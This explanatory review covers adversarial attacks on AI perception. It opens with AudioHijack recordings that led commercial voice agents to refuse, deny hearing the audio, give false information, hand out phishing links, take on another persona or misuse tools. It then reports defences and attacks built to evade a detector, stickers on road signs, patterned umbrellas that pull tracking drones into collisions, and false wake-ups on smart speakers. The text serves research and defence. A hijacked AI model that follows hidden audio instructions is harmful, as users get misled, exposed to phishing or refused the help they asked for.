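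The researchers also attacked three commercial voice agents, one from Microsoft's Azure service and two from the French company Mistral AI. For each kind of misbehaviour, they chose 50 recordings that had already worked on a local model and sent them to the companies' systems as files. The table shows how often the agents misbehaved as planned.

| Planned misbehaviour | Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral's Voxtral Mini | Mistral's Voxtral Small |
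|---|---|---|---|
| Denies that it can hear the audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Gives false information | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Gives a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopts a different persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

The researchers preselected recordings that worked on their local models, so these figures are higher than they would be for all the recordings they made. Even so, the local models were similar enough to the commercial agents for many attacks to work on both.

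Chen and colleagues report no tests through a loudspeaker or on a phone or smart speaker. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026) played sounds through the air in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*. With full knowledge of the model, they could make systems such as Qwen2-Audio respond as if someone had used a wake phrase, or carry out a harmful command. They also designed background noise that made the models' answers to other users worse. The two studies suggest that playback does not rule out attacks on this kind of model, but they do not show that AudioHijack's recordings would still work when played through the air.

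AudioHijack disguises its changes as the natural echo of a room. The researchers measured the energy of these changes at between about one thousandth and one seven-hundredth of the recording's energy. But they compared the altered recording with a version of the original that already had an echo, so these figures leave out the echo. The study had no human listeners, so the claim that people would not notice the changes rests on acoustic measurements alone.

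Most of the defences that Chen and colleagues tried helped little:

- Warning the model about such attacks in its instructions usually reduced their success by less than seven percentage points.
- Asking the model to check whether its answer matched the user's request exposed only 28% of attacks. It missed nearly all of those in which the model just refused or said that it could not hear.
- Comparing the model's output before and after filtering or resampling the sound was only slightly better than guessing.
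- Hiding part of the recording from the model and measuring how its output changed worked better, but still produced too many errors for a security system.

The best defence examined the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of the input affects the next word. Successful attacks shifted attention from the user's request to the altered recording. A detector based on this shift found 93% of the attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct. When the researchers designed attacks to evade the detector, it found only 69% of them, and the attacks' success rate fell by no more than ten percentage points. The defence also needs access to the model's internal values, so customers who can only send recordings to a commercial service cannot use it.

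### Why attacks transfer poorly between recognisers

Image perturbations made for one network often fool others, but targeted attacks on speech recognisers have usually failed to transfer in this way, even between two recognisers with the same design and training data. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) notes that few studies of speech attacks claim any transfer.

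In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues investigated why attacks made for one speech recogniser rarely transfer to another. They first changed parts of DeepSpeech, but no change raised the transfer rate above zero. They then built a much simpler recogniser for the spoken digits one to nine and trained five copies of it. Between these copies, 42% of targeted attacks transferred, so they could measure the effect of changing one part at a time.

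| Version of the small recogniser | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|
| Original | 42% |
| Learned processing replaces the fixed conversion of sound into features | 60% |
| A convolutional layer replaces the recurrent layer, which carries information over time | 88% |
| One label for the whole recording, instead of a sequence of letters | 99% |
| Larger vocabulary | 19% |
| Longer sequences of words | 4% |

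Transfer depended heavily on the format of the output. Almost every attack transferred when the recogniser gave a single label, as an image classifier does, but longer word sequences nearly eliminated transfer. Only 19% of attacks transferred when the researchers trained the same design on images of handwritten digits, so sound itself was not the obstacle. However, this is not a fair comparison between sound and pictures in general, because they had to turn each image into one long line of numbers, which separated neighbouring pixels.

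Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, tested how the output an attack aims for affects whether it works on other networks. They made an image attack more demanding by specifying the network's first, second and third choices of label, and so on, instead of only the first. The attack still worked more than 95% of the time on the original network, but its success on another network fell from over 30% to about 10%, the rate expected from guessing. They also made a speech attack less demanding by trying only to add the word "But" to the start of a transcript. This transferred in 18% of cases on average, whereas earlier attempts to transfer whole sentences had all failed.

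Olivier and colleagues build on Ilyas and colleagues' idea that perturbations transfer when models share non-robust features. To make a recogniser output a whole chosen sentence, an attacker must control many features at once, so the models must share more of them for the attack to transfer. Speech contains much redundant information, so two recognisers can learn to transcribe it accurately from different parts of the signal. This fits the earlier finding that removing faint components of speech disrupts several commercial recognisers, because spoiling a transcript requires much less control than choosing it.

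*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* argues that many attacks fail to transfer because they are too closely fitted to one model, rather than mainly because the models differ. With more robust perturbations, five of ten commands transferred to other recognisers at a moderate noise level. Both explanations could be right, since a perturbation that withstands distortion may also depend less on the details of one network.

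### Shared training and shared audio encoders

Many newer recognisers first learn from unlabelled speech, for example by predicting hidden parts of a recording, and then learn to transcribe. Olivier and colleagues found that this pretraining makes perturbations designed for one recogniser much more likely to fool another. They made perturbations for 85 sentences with two pretrained recognisers and tested them on 12 others. The perturbations had about one thousandth of the energy of the speech.

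The transcripts matched between 50% and 81% of the attacker's planned words on six recognisers pretrained on similar data. The match was about 20% on two recognisers that had learned from other collections of speech, and below 8% on the four without this kind of pretraining. These are percentages of words, so many of the planned sentences were not transcribed in full.

The pretrained recognisers were also more accurate, which could have affected the comparison. Olivier and colleagues therefore included a pretrained version of Wav2Vec2 trained on only ten hours of transcribed speech. It made about as many errors on ordinary recordings as a version of the same size without pretraining. Perturbations from a larger pretrained model made the pretrained version produce about 43% of the planned characters, compared with about 7% for the other version. This is good evidence that pretraining, rather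 than accuracy, makes recognisers more vulnerable to these perturbations. The researchers suggest that predicting the sound itself forces models to learn more of the same features, but they did not measure this overlap directly.

Attacks can also transfer between models that share an audio encoder, the component that processes sound. Mistral's Voxtral Mini and Voxtral Small have the same encoder but different language models. AudioHijack recordings made on a local copy of Voxtral Mini caused the planned misbehaviour in an average of 72% of tests on the commercial Mini and 45% on the commercial Small. An attacker with a copy of the encoder effectively has white-box access to the first part of both systems. The attack succeeded least often when it had to produce an exact web link, which is consistent with precise outputs transferring less easily. Chen and colleagues say that attacks still don't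 transfer well enough between different families of models.

Untargeted attacks now transfer more widely. Liao and colleagues' regenerated speech, made with Whisper-small, caused word error rates of 53% in Whisper-large, 40% in a HuBERT recogniser and 42% in Wav2Vec2. HuBERT and Wav2Vec2 process sound differently from Whisper, so the attack did not depend on a shared encoder. However, it altered features from another pretrained speech model, which may capture much of what all these recognisers use.

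A transfer rate can also be high because the attack has an easier task. Fang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Masking Adversarial Attack on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, mixed two spoken commands and added a perturbation so that the recogniser would transcribe only one of them. Perturbations made for one recogniser worked on Whisper in 52% of cases and on Microsoft's Azure service in 48%. But the chosen command was already audible in the recording, so the attack only had to suppress the other speaker. On the original recogniser, turning up the volume of the chosen command was enough in 62% of trials. These rates are therefore weak evidence of how well an attacker could plant words that nobody spoke.

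### Attacks on the microphone

Some attacks on voice assistants exploit the microphone rather than anything the recogniser has learned. People cannot hear ultrasound, but a microphone can turn it into a signal at the pitches of ordinary speech, because a small part of the microphone's output depends on the square of the sound pressure. If the strength of an ultrasonic tone varies as 1 + m, where m follows the sound wave of a spoken command, squaring it gives 1 + 2m + m², and the 2m term carries the command. A laser beam of varying brightness can also make some microphones produce the electrical signal that a voice would.

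In both cases, a person who played back the recording could hear the command, and the recogniser transcribes it correctly. But a recording of an adversarial song may still sound like music to a person while the recogniser transcribes it as a command. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, likewise lists attacks on sensors separately from adversarial attacks.

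The two kinds of attack also need different remedies. A recogniser that used exactly the same cues as people would still act on a command sent by ultrasound or laser, so better training would not stop these attacks. A manufacturer would have to change the microphone, shield it from light or filter its signal.

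## Trials with drones and driverless vehicles

Distance, light and movement change how a printed pattern appears to a camera, much as a room changes a sound. Someone altering an image file sets every pixel the model receives, but on a road sign they control only the surface, which a passing car photographs from many positions.

### What a printed pattern has to withstand

Fine detail disappears with distance. If a car's camera shows a stop sign 75 centimetres wide as 75 pixels wide from 10 metres away, the sign will be only about 19 pixels wide from 40 metres. One centimetre of the sign then fills a quarter of a pixel instead of a whole one, and the camera blends it with whatever is next to it. A slanted view squeezes a pattern on the sign in one direction, and motion smears it. In an image file, changing the brightness by two or three levels out of 255 is enough to fool many networks, but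 moving from sun to shade changes the pattern's brightness by far more than that.

A pattern that works under these conditions usually has to be strong and fairly coarse, which makes it visible to people. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) explains that attacks on object detectors need large perturbations because the camera has to pick them up. The perturbations are especially noticeable on traffic signs, which have plain, uniform designs.

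Such a pattern can be visible as long as it looks harmless. For example, Waseda University's *A paper got accepted!* describes patches that look like ordinary street graffiti. *ShapeShifter* (2018) describes stop signs that a standard detector misread, and calls their patterns overt. It says a person would probably notice the patterns and might guess their purpose, but would still recognise the sign.

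Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2024) write in *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving* that flat patches that mislead networks estimating distance from a single camera affect only a small area and fail from many viewpoints. They instead designed a texture for the surface of a three-dimensional object.

Li and colleagues' survey of robots and vehicles lists 14 attacks on visual recognition as physical, but four of them were tested only on data from a driving simulator or a game engine.

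### Does movement protect a vehicle?

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that these obstacles largely protect driverless cars. A perturbation might hide a stop sign from a car at one distance, but the car would recognize the sign at others and could take a majority vote over many video frames.

Researchers used three methods to make adversarial versions of 100 stop-sign pictures, printed them on office paper and photographed them from two distances. The prints were much smaller than real signs, so these distances correspond to a few metres on a road. The table shows how often YOLO, a widely used object detector, found the sign.

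| Printed picture | Found from 0.5 m | Found from 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Altered in one step | 57% | 29% |
| Altered in many small steps | 29% | 27% |
| Altered by a search for a smaller change | 34% | 33% |

The perturbations had no clear effect from 1.5 metres, but the detector also missed most of the unaltered signs at that distance, so the test could hardly show that a car would be safe. The same study also tested coarser perturbations made for a traffic-sign classifier, and one type worked better from farther away. YOLO found 47% of the signs altered this way from 0.5 metres and only 7% from 1.5 metres, compared with 67% and 30% of unaltered signs. Distance therefore weakens fine patterns, but not necessarily coarse ones.

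The researchers also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely misread the altered signs. It labelled one a sports ball, but only in two frames.

A majority vote works well if each frame has a modest, independent chance of error. With a 30% chance of error per frame, the majority of 11 frames is wrong only about 8% of the time. But if a pattern fools the detector in 70% of frames, the majority is wrong 92% of the time. The argument therefore depends on whether one pattern can work from most viewpoints, which Lu and colleagues left open.

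OpenAI responded to the argument that adversarial patterns are fragile within days, in *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017). An ordinary adversarial picture of a cat, which a network had labelled a desktop computer, no longer fooled the network when the picture was enlarged by 0.2%, which supported the argument. But OpenAI also produced pictures that fooled the network across a range of scales and perspectives.

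*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives the general principle. Instead of maximising the loss for one picture, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ that maximises the average loss over many views,

E[L(t(x + δ), y)],

where t is a randomly chosen change of distance, angle or lighting. The perturbation can then rely only on patterns that still affect the network after most of these changes. The same work produced solid objects that fooled classifiers. One was a 3D-printed turtle, which a network labelled a rifle from most angles, according to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019).

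These results concerned classifiers, but a car needs a detector, which also has to find the object in the picture. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017), from the same group as the original argument, showed that another team's altered stop signs did not fool two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. The same signs had fooled a classifier that received pictures cropped to the sign.

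That defence did not last long either. By December, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, had fooled both detectors, including with physical objects, although they needed large perturbations. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) then used posters and stickers to hide a stop sign from a detector, and other stickers to make it report nonexistent stop signs. In a video test described in Robohub's *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, YOLO missed the stickered sign in almost all frames as the distance and angle changed.

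Movement therefore makes an attack harder but does not prevent it. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) similarly found that carefully designed examples could still deceive software that follows objects from frame to frame.

A different objection, from Gilmer and colleagues, is that someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, with far less effort and expertise than it takes to fool the detector. The later successes do not answer this objection. Cars also have to cope with signs that have blown over and with junctions where a sign is missing. Fooling a detector is good evidence of a weakness in the detector, but the danger on the road depends on the rest of the car. This is one reason researchers have also tested sign recognition in cars on sale.

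### How a drone keeps its distance from a person

Some camera drones can follow a person automatically. Their errors are easier to connect to physical consequences, because the output of one neural network directly controls where the drone flies. *FlyTrap* describes the usual control loop:

1. The user selects a person on the screen, and the drone stores that picture as a template.
2. For every new video frame, a neural network called a tracker looks for the part that best matches the template. It proposes several rectangles, known as bounding boxes, each with a confidence score.
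3. The drone uses the box with the highest score. It turns or changes height to keep the box in the middle of the frame.
4. It moves forwards if the box is smaller than it was at the start and backwards if it is larger. The next frame then shows the person from the new position.

Such a drone does not measure the distance directly. It relies on the fact that apparent size falls in proportion to one over distance. A person of width W at distance D appears with a width of

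w = fW/D

pixels, where f is a constant of the camera. If the drone starts at distance D₀, it tries to keep the box at fW/D₀. Now suppose that the tracker reports only a fraction s of the true width. The drone stops when s · fW/D = fW/D₀, which gives D = s · D₀. A drone set to hold 10 metres therefore settles at 5 metres if the box has half its true width and height.

The fraction refers to width or height, not area. A box with half the correct area has sides about 71% of the correct length, so the drone would settle at about 7.1 metres.

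If the fraction is constant, the drone stops somewhere, but the result is different if the fraction shrinks as the drone approaches. The table uses a person half a metre wide and a camera with f = 1,000, so the drone is set to keep the box 50 pixels wide.

| Actual distance | Correct width | Always half the correct width | Fraction shrinks with distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 50 | 25 | 25 |
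| 7.5 m | 67 | 33 | 25 |
| 5 m | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| 2.5 m | 200 | 100 | 25 |

In the third column, the box reaches 50 pixels at 5 metres and the drone stops. In the last column, the box never reaches 50 pixels, so the drone keeps moving forwards until it hits something or another safety system intervenes.

### The umbrella trials

*FlyTrap*, presented at the security conference NDSS in February 2026, tested both cases with patterned umbrellas that the person being followed points at the camera. Earlier attacks on trackers used printed sheets of paper, which are barely visible from the air, or screens and projectors, which are hard to carry or use in daylight. The researchers, at the University of California, Irvine, point out that the technique could protect someone from a stalker but could also bring down a police or security drone.

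They first used recorded videos and four trackers whose parameters they knew. Their score is the share of frames in which the tracker confidently places a small enough box inside the umbrella, averaged over a range of limits for size and confidence. Patterns designed to shrink the box further as the drone approaches scored 53.6% on average. Simpler patterns scored 33.9%, and an ordinary photograph of the tracked person printed on the umbrella scored 36.0%. When the trackers followed a different person in a different place, the photograph scored only 12.6%, while the patterns designed for an approaching drone scored 34.0%.

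The researchers then printed umbrellas and tested them on a drone they had built, again with known trackers. For safety, someone carried the drone along the ground towards the umbrella, instead of flying it, until the box returned to its original size. They tested six combinations of tracker and pattern from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres. Every run ended within 9 metres of the umbrella, the range of a net gun, and all but one ended within 6 metres. The two approach-dependent patterns brought the drone within half a metre in all seven runs, while the other four never did.

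Some of the runs started within 9 metres, which makes the 100% success rate for that limit less impressive. The half-metre result is more informative. A pattern that shrank the box by a constant fraction would have to reduce it to about 8% of its proper width to bring a drone that close from 6 metres. The difference between the two kinds of pattern is therefore to be expected. However, because the drone was carried by hand, the trials did not include the effects of wind, momentum or any automatic braking.

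For the black-box tests, the researchers flew three commercial drones, ten times each, without access to their tracking software.

| Drone | Starting distance | Ended within 9 m | Ended within 6 m | Ended within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | does not apply | does not apply | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | does not apply | does not apply | 8 of 10 |

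*FlyTrap* counts coming within half a metre as a crash, since the person can then hit the drone with the umbrella. In one recorded flight, the Mini 4 Pro's display showed the box locked onto a small part of the umbrella while the drone flew forwards at 5 metres per second and descended. This is good evidence that the shrunken box caused the approach. The success rates are much less certain, because six successes in ten flights are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 26% and 88%.

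Only one of the umbrellas worked on the commercial drones. Its pattern, which resembled a standing person, was made to attack a tracker called MixFormer and was one of the simpler patterns rather than an approach-dependent one. The simpler patterns also did better on trackers they had not been made for, scoring 13.1% on average compared with 4.0% for the approach-dependent ones.

The person-like shape matters because a tracker that follows a small picture of a person may be using a feature that people would recognise too. If so, it mistakes the picture for the person, and the control software then calculates the wrong distance. On videos of familiar people and places, the photograph scored 46.3% against MixFormer, compared with 42.0% for the simpler pattern. The main results for the commercial drones do not include flights with a plain umbrella or a printed photograph, so they do not show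 how much the computed pattern added. They show that these drones are vulnerable, but are weak evidence that imperceptible or non-robust features are responsible.

The researchers also asked 200 people in the United States about the umbrellas. Of the respondents, 78.6% did not think it abnormal to use an umbrella on a dry day. About 13% found the pattern eye-catching and 5.9% found it suspicious, while 26.7% said none of the umbrellas they saw was suspicious. The exact percentages fit 187 answers rather than 200. The survey suggests that most people would think the umbrella harmless, but it does not show that the umbrella would go unnoticed. Nor did it test how suspicious people look when they crouch behind an umbrella and point it at a drone, which the researchers found made the attack more effective.

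Software that checks the tracker's output for inconsistencies gave limited protection. One system checks whether the tracker's box moves like a pedestrian. It detected 60.7% of the standard attacks but only 2.8% of those designed to evade it. Another compares the box with the output of a separate detector and with the person's posture. It detected 52.4% of the attacks designed to evade it, but ordinary umbrellas triggered false alarms 66.3% of the time.

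The attack has other limits. The researchers mainly studied drones within 20 metres, the usual range for following a person. The most effective patterns required knowledge of the tracker, and they were poorly suited to long distances because the training videos were mostly close-up.

### Earlier attacks on drones

In 2023, a group in Germany tried to steer a drone with a pattern, or patch, carried by a second drone. They attacked PULP-Frontnet, a network that lets a very small drone follow a person by estimating the person's position and orientation from a greyscale picture of only 160 by 96 pixels. The first study, *Flying Adversarial Patches* (Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues, 2023), used only recorded pictures. It showed that a patch could shift the estimated position towards one the attacker had chosen.

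The group then tested the idea in flight. Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues (2023), in *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches*, tried to pull the target drone along a chosen path that moved up to half a metre to either side. They measured its average distance from the path:

| What the target drone could see | Average distance from the path |
|---|---|
| A person | 0.57 m |
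| The attacking drone | 0.47 m |
| A person and the attacking drone | 0.34 m |

The person helped to produce the lowest figure, which looks like the attacker's best result. In the second half of that test, the person distracted the target drone from the patch and happened to walk in a way that kept the drone closer to the path. Even a drone hovering in the middle of the path would never have been more than half a metre from it. The flights show that a patch can draw a drone away from the person it is following, but they do not show precise control. The patch also caused so much drag that the attacking drone could not fly fast.

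Other attacks target visual odometry, which estimates how far a drone's camera has travelled by tracking how the scene shifts between frames. Hanfeld and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Nemcovsky and others that placed patches at fixed positions, both in a simulation and in a real setting. The patches severely distorted the estimated distance, even though the attack had to work over a sequence of frames and from different angles.

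Drones can also use two cameras to avoid obstacles. *FlyTrap* credits Zhou and colleagues with some of the first work on attacking such systems. In their method, the attacker projects light into the cameras from up to about 6 metres away. This interferes with the sensor, as a laser aimed at a microphone does. A printed pattern can cause errors in the depth calculation without interfering with the sensor.

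### Stripes and stereo depth

A stereo camera has two lenses side by side. A nearby object shifts more between the two pictures than a distant one, and the size of the shift, called the disparity, gives the distance:

distance = f · B / disparity,

where B is the gap between the lenses. To find the disparity, the software compares a small part of the left picture with different positions in the right one and chooses the best match.

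Repeated patterns can have several equally good matches. Suppose f is 1,000 pixels and the lenses are 0.3 metres apart. An object 10 metres away then has a disparity of 30 pixels. If it has vertical stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, the stripes also line up at 20 and 40 pixels, which correspond to 15 and 7.5 metres. The software cannot determine which distance is correct from the stripes alone.

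The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes work by researchers there and at two Japanese universities for the November 2026 security conference ACM CCS. They found that repeated patterns could make an obstacle seem much closer or farther away than it was. The same weakness appeared in several sensors, older matching algorithms and AI models. In one test, the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of the vehicle appear close enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The pattern did not have to cover the whole scene.

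The university's announcement gives no error rates, so it does not show how often this happens or whether the AI models did better than the older algorithms. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, says the problem can also occur naturally. A fence with evenly spaced slats, for example, forms a repeated pattern.

Non-robust features cannot explain the older algorithms' errors, because these algorithms compare the two pictures by a fixed rule and learn no features from labelled data. The striped area itself lacks the information needed to choose the right match. People can make a similar mistake with repetitive wallpaper, which can look nearer or farther away than it really is when their eyes match the wrong parts of the pattern.

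Neural networks complicate this explanation because they can use the rest of the picture to resolve the ambiguity. In *DepthVanish*, Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested a small patch with a plainly repeated pattern 7 metres away, and a network estimated its distance as 7.1 metres. Earlier attacks had spread repeated patterns over the entire image, which leaves a network fewer clues. The team needed a more structured pattern to mislead the network with a small patch. Their patches also misled Intel's RealSense, a commercial depth camera.

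*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) also points to a mixture of causes. Its method searched for disruptive combinations of simple visual traits rather than adjusting individual pixels, and repeated blocks were among the three most important traits. The researchers tested the patterns with a ground vehicle approaching to within 2 metres. Even in difficult conditions such as low light, the method caused large errors in more than 40% of the measured points, while attacks that adjusted individual pixels caused almost none. The vehicle had no separate depth sensor, so the researchers estimated the correct depths from the camera images.

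Ambiguity is therefore enough to explain the errors of the older algorithms. Attackers can also use it as a starting point against networks, but whether the attack works also depends on how the network uses the surrounding picture. Attacks can also work without repetition. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a texture for a whole car that makes it blend into the background in the estimated depth map.

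The two causes need different fixes. The University of Florida team changed the older algorithms to recognise repeated patterns and avoid choosing a wrong depth, and modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns. Rampazzi contrasts this with simply training on more data. Another camera could also supply the missing information. In the striped example, a third lens 0.21 metres from the first would give matches at disparities of 11, 21 and 31 pixels, which correspond to depths of about 19, 10 and 6.8 metres. The original pair allowed depths of 15, 10 and 7.5 metres, so only 10 metres fits both.

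## Observations of products in ordinary use

Researchers design attacks to succeed, so their results give little idea of how often a product fails when nobody is attacking it. The best measurements of everyday failures come from smart speakers, because researchers can play ordinary speech to them for days and count the mistakes.

### Smart speakers that wake without being called

A smart speaker listens constantly for its wake word, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri". When it detects the word, it starts sending sound to the manufacturer's servers. Sometimes it wakes even when nobody has said the word.

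For *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020), Schönherr, Golla and colleagues placed 11 smart speakers about a metre from a loudspeaker in a soundproof room. They played 13 days of English audio, including television series, news and collections of speech used to train recognisers. Light sensors detected when a smart speaker's indicator lit up. The team played everything twice, then replayed each suspicious passage ten times to confirm the result. They discarded cases where someone had said the wake word or a related one, such as "Alexander".

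The table gives the results for the English wake words.

| Wake word | False triggers in 312 hours of audio | Hours of audio per trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Cortana (Microsoft) | 198 | 1.6 |
| Alexa (Amazon) | 100 | 3.1 |
| Computer (Amazon) | 80 | 3.9 |
| Amazon (Amazon) | 67 | 4.7 |
| Echo (Amazon) | 43 | 7.3 |
| OK Google, Hey Google | 23 | 14 |
| Hey Siri (Apple) | 9 | 35 |

These are counts of distinct passages. They leave out wake-ups the team could not reproduce, but include passages that woke a speaker on only some replays.

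In *When Speakers Are All Ears* (2020), Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues played 134 hours of 12 television series to seven speakers, twice in the United States and twice in the United Kingdom. Their headline figure of up to 0.95 false wake-ups an hour comes from the worst speaker on its worst show, an older Echo Dot set to wake to "Echo" during *Riverdale*. Across both American rounds, that speaker woke to 53 distinct passages, or between 0.2 and 0.4 wake-ups an hour, depending on how many passages woke it both times.

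The two studies disagree most about Apple's HomePod. Dubois and colleagues found 51 distinct false wake-ups in 134 hours of audio, while Schönherr and colleagues found 9 in 312 hours. Much of the gap is probably because Dubois and colleagues counted wake-ups that happened only once. About nine of the HomePod's 51, fewer than a fifth, recurred in more than three quarters of the plays. The shows and the test rooms also differed.

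For every smart speaker that Dubois and colleagues tested, most of the sounds that caused a false wake-up did so in fewer than a quarter of the plays. The recording was the same each time, but playing it through the air changes it slightly. Such small differences matter only if the sound already lies close to the detector's decision boundary.

Schönherr and colleagues found the score threshold for waking an Amazon Echo. Its wake-word model takes up less than two megabytes and scores each sound from 0 to 1. The speaker normally wakes when the score is above 0.57, but the threshold drops to 0.43 while the speaker is playing music or in a call. The lower threshold helps it detect the wake word over the music but also causes more false wake-ups.

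### What the false triggers sound like

Many false triggers also sound like the wake word to people. Schönherr and colleagues report that "a lesson" was mistaken for "Alexa", "commuter" for "Computer" and "a city" for "Hey Siri". A wake word that works in one language can fail in another. The Chinese for "big brother", *dàgē*, often woke speakers set to "Echo", and the German "Am Sonntag" ("on Sunday"), which is common in weather forecasts, sounds like "Amazon".

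To find out which sounds matter, the team played 50,000 English words in ten synthetic voices and found 826 triggers across the speakers. They measured how far each word was from the wake word by counting the speech sounds they would have to replace, drop or add to turn one into the other. Of the 100 words closest to "Computer" by this measure, 32 woke the speaker. Even if all 826 triggers had belonged to one speaker, it would have woken to fewer than 2% of the 50,000 words.

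The measure predicted triggers best when it weighted different changes differently. In the version that fitted best, an added sound counted about a sixth as much as a replaced one. This suggests that a detector mainly checks whether the expected sounds occur in roughly the right order, and largely ignores extra ones. For example, speakers set to "Alexa" were triggered by "All acts of", which contains the l, k and s of "Alexa" in the right order, with a t and a v added.

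Dubois and colleagues found similar patterns in television dialogue. Phrases such as "they secretly" and "I'm sorry" activated "Hey Siri" speakers. In these phrases, a word that rhymes with "hey" or "hi" comes before a hissing consonant and an "i" or "ee" vowel. For "Echo", a vowel next to a k or g was often enough to activate the speaker, as in "pickle" and "head coach".

Phonetic similarity does not explain every trigger. Only 255 of the 826 triggers in the word test fitted the distance measure well enough for Schönherr and colleagues to use them. The measure is crude because it ignores pitch, speed and loudness. Some speakers also complicated the comparison by responding to two wake words. A ringing phone in one series woke a speaker set to "Amazon", and a car horn in another woke one set to "Alexa", but six hours of recorded noise without speech or music woke none.

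Dubois and colleagues read the subtitles of some triggers aloud and often could not wake the speaker, so the actor's voice, the accent or the background music must have contributed. Singing, Spanish dialogue and mumbled speech caused many of the false wake-ups. The speakers also missed real wake words. The word "computer" appeared 60 times in the subtitles but woke a speaker only 12 times. The researchers infer that the manufacturer tries to make its speakers ignore the word in ordinary conversation, but some of the 48 misses could be errors.

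A small model that relies on a few coarse cues and has to accept many voices and accents can be expected to confuse sounds that people also find similar, so those errors don't require a hidden pattern. Cues that people ignore could have caused the unexplained triggers, but nobody has shown that they did.

### What happens to the recordings

The large manufacturers check the wake word a second time with a bigger model on their servers. According to Schönherr and colleagues, this model also accepted about half of the false triggers for some wake words, but only 8 of 197 for Cortana. The Echo had already uploaded at least one or two seconds of sound by the time of this check. If the server model also accepted the false trigger, the Echo could upload 10 seconds or more. In tests by Dubois and colleagues, a tenth of the HomePod's false wake-ups lasted at least 10 seconds, long enough to catch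 part of a private conversation.

Both teams detected wake-ups mainly by the speaker's light. This is reliable for most products, but a Xiaomi speaker seemed to upload uncertain cases for checking without lighting up, so the counts for that model may be too low. All these measurements are from 2019 and 2020, and manufacturers have since changed their software.

Recordings made when voice assistants woke by mistake have led to lawsuits. Apple agreed at the end of 2024 to pay $95 million to settle a US class action over Siri, and Google agreed in January 2026 to pay $68 million over Google Assistant. Both companies denied wrongdoing. The sums indicate that the problem affected enough customers to be costly, but they do not establish how often it happened.

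### Traffic signs and cars on sale

Many new cars use a camera to recognize traffic signs and display them to the driver. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled one such commercial system in real driving conditions. A larger test, presented at NDSS in 2025, suggests that this result does not hold for most cars.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four borrowed or rented cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They put stickers on stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs to keep the cars from recognising them. They had no access to the cars' software, so they made the stickers by applying three published methods to each of two openly available stand-in models. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which made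 30 combinations of method, stand-in, car and sign. The team tested each combination three times, driving at 5 mph on the roof of a car park.

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car showed the correct sign every time. In the other two, both involving the same car's stop-sign function, the attack succeeded in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar research models. Three runs are too few to judge any one combination, since an attack that works half the time would fail three times in a row one time in eight. But 84 failures in 90 runs are good evidence that these attacks rarely work on these cars.

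Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars store the signs they detect. To test this, they showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars had stored the sign in every trial. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car must fool it during the whole approach, because the car stores the sign after a single clear detection. This is much harder than fooling it in most video frames.

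Suppose that a car needs one second to register a sign, remembers it afterwards, and has the sign in view for five seconds. An attack with an independent 50% chance of working in each second hides the sign on only 0.5⁵, or about 3%, of approaches. The car's memory makes a fake sign more likely to succeed. If the car has an independent 50% chance of accepting the fake in each second, it registers the sign on about 97% of approaches. The team did not try fake signs on the commercial cars, so the low success rate does not show that the cars are safe from them.

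The researchers also retested the three methods (RP₂, SIB and FTE) on six research models and calculated how memory would change the results.

| Method | Success in the original paper | Success per frame in the retest | Calculated success with memory | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 18.9% | 42.6% | 14.5% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 35.7% | 11.0% | 0 of 10 |

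Accounting for memory brings the calculated rates close to those on the cars, but memory can't be the whole explanation. The only car without memory resisted every attack, while the car that failed had memory, so the cars' recognition models must differ in other ways that matter. The calculation also treats successive stretches of road as independent, but a sticker that fools the camera at 20 metres may well fool it at 18. If so, hiding a sign is easier than calculated.

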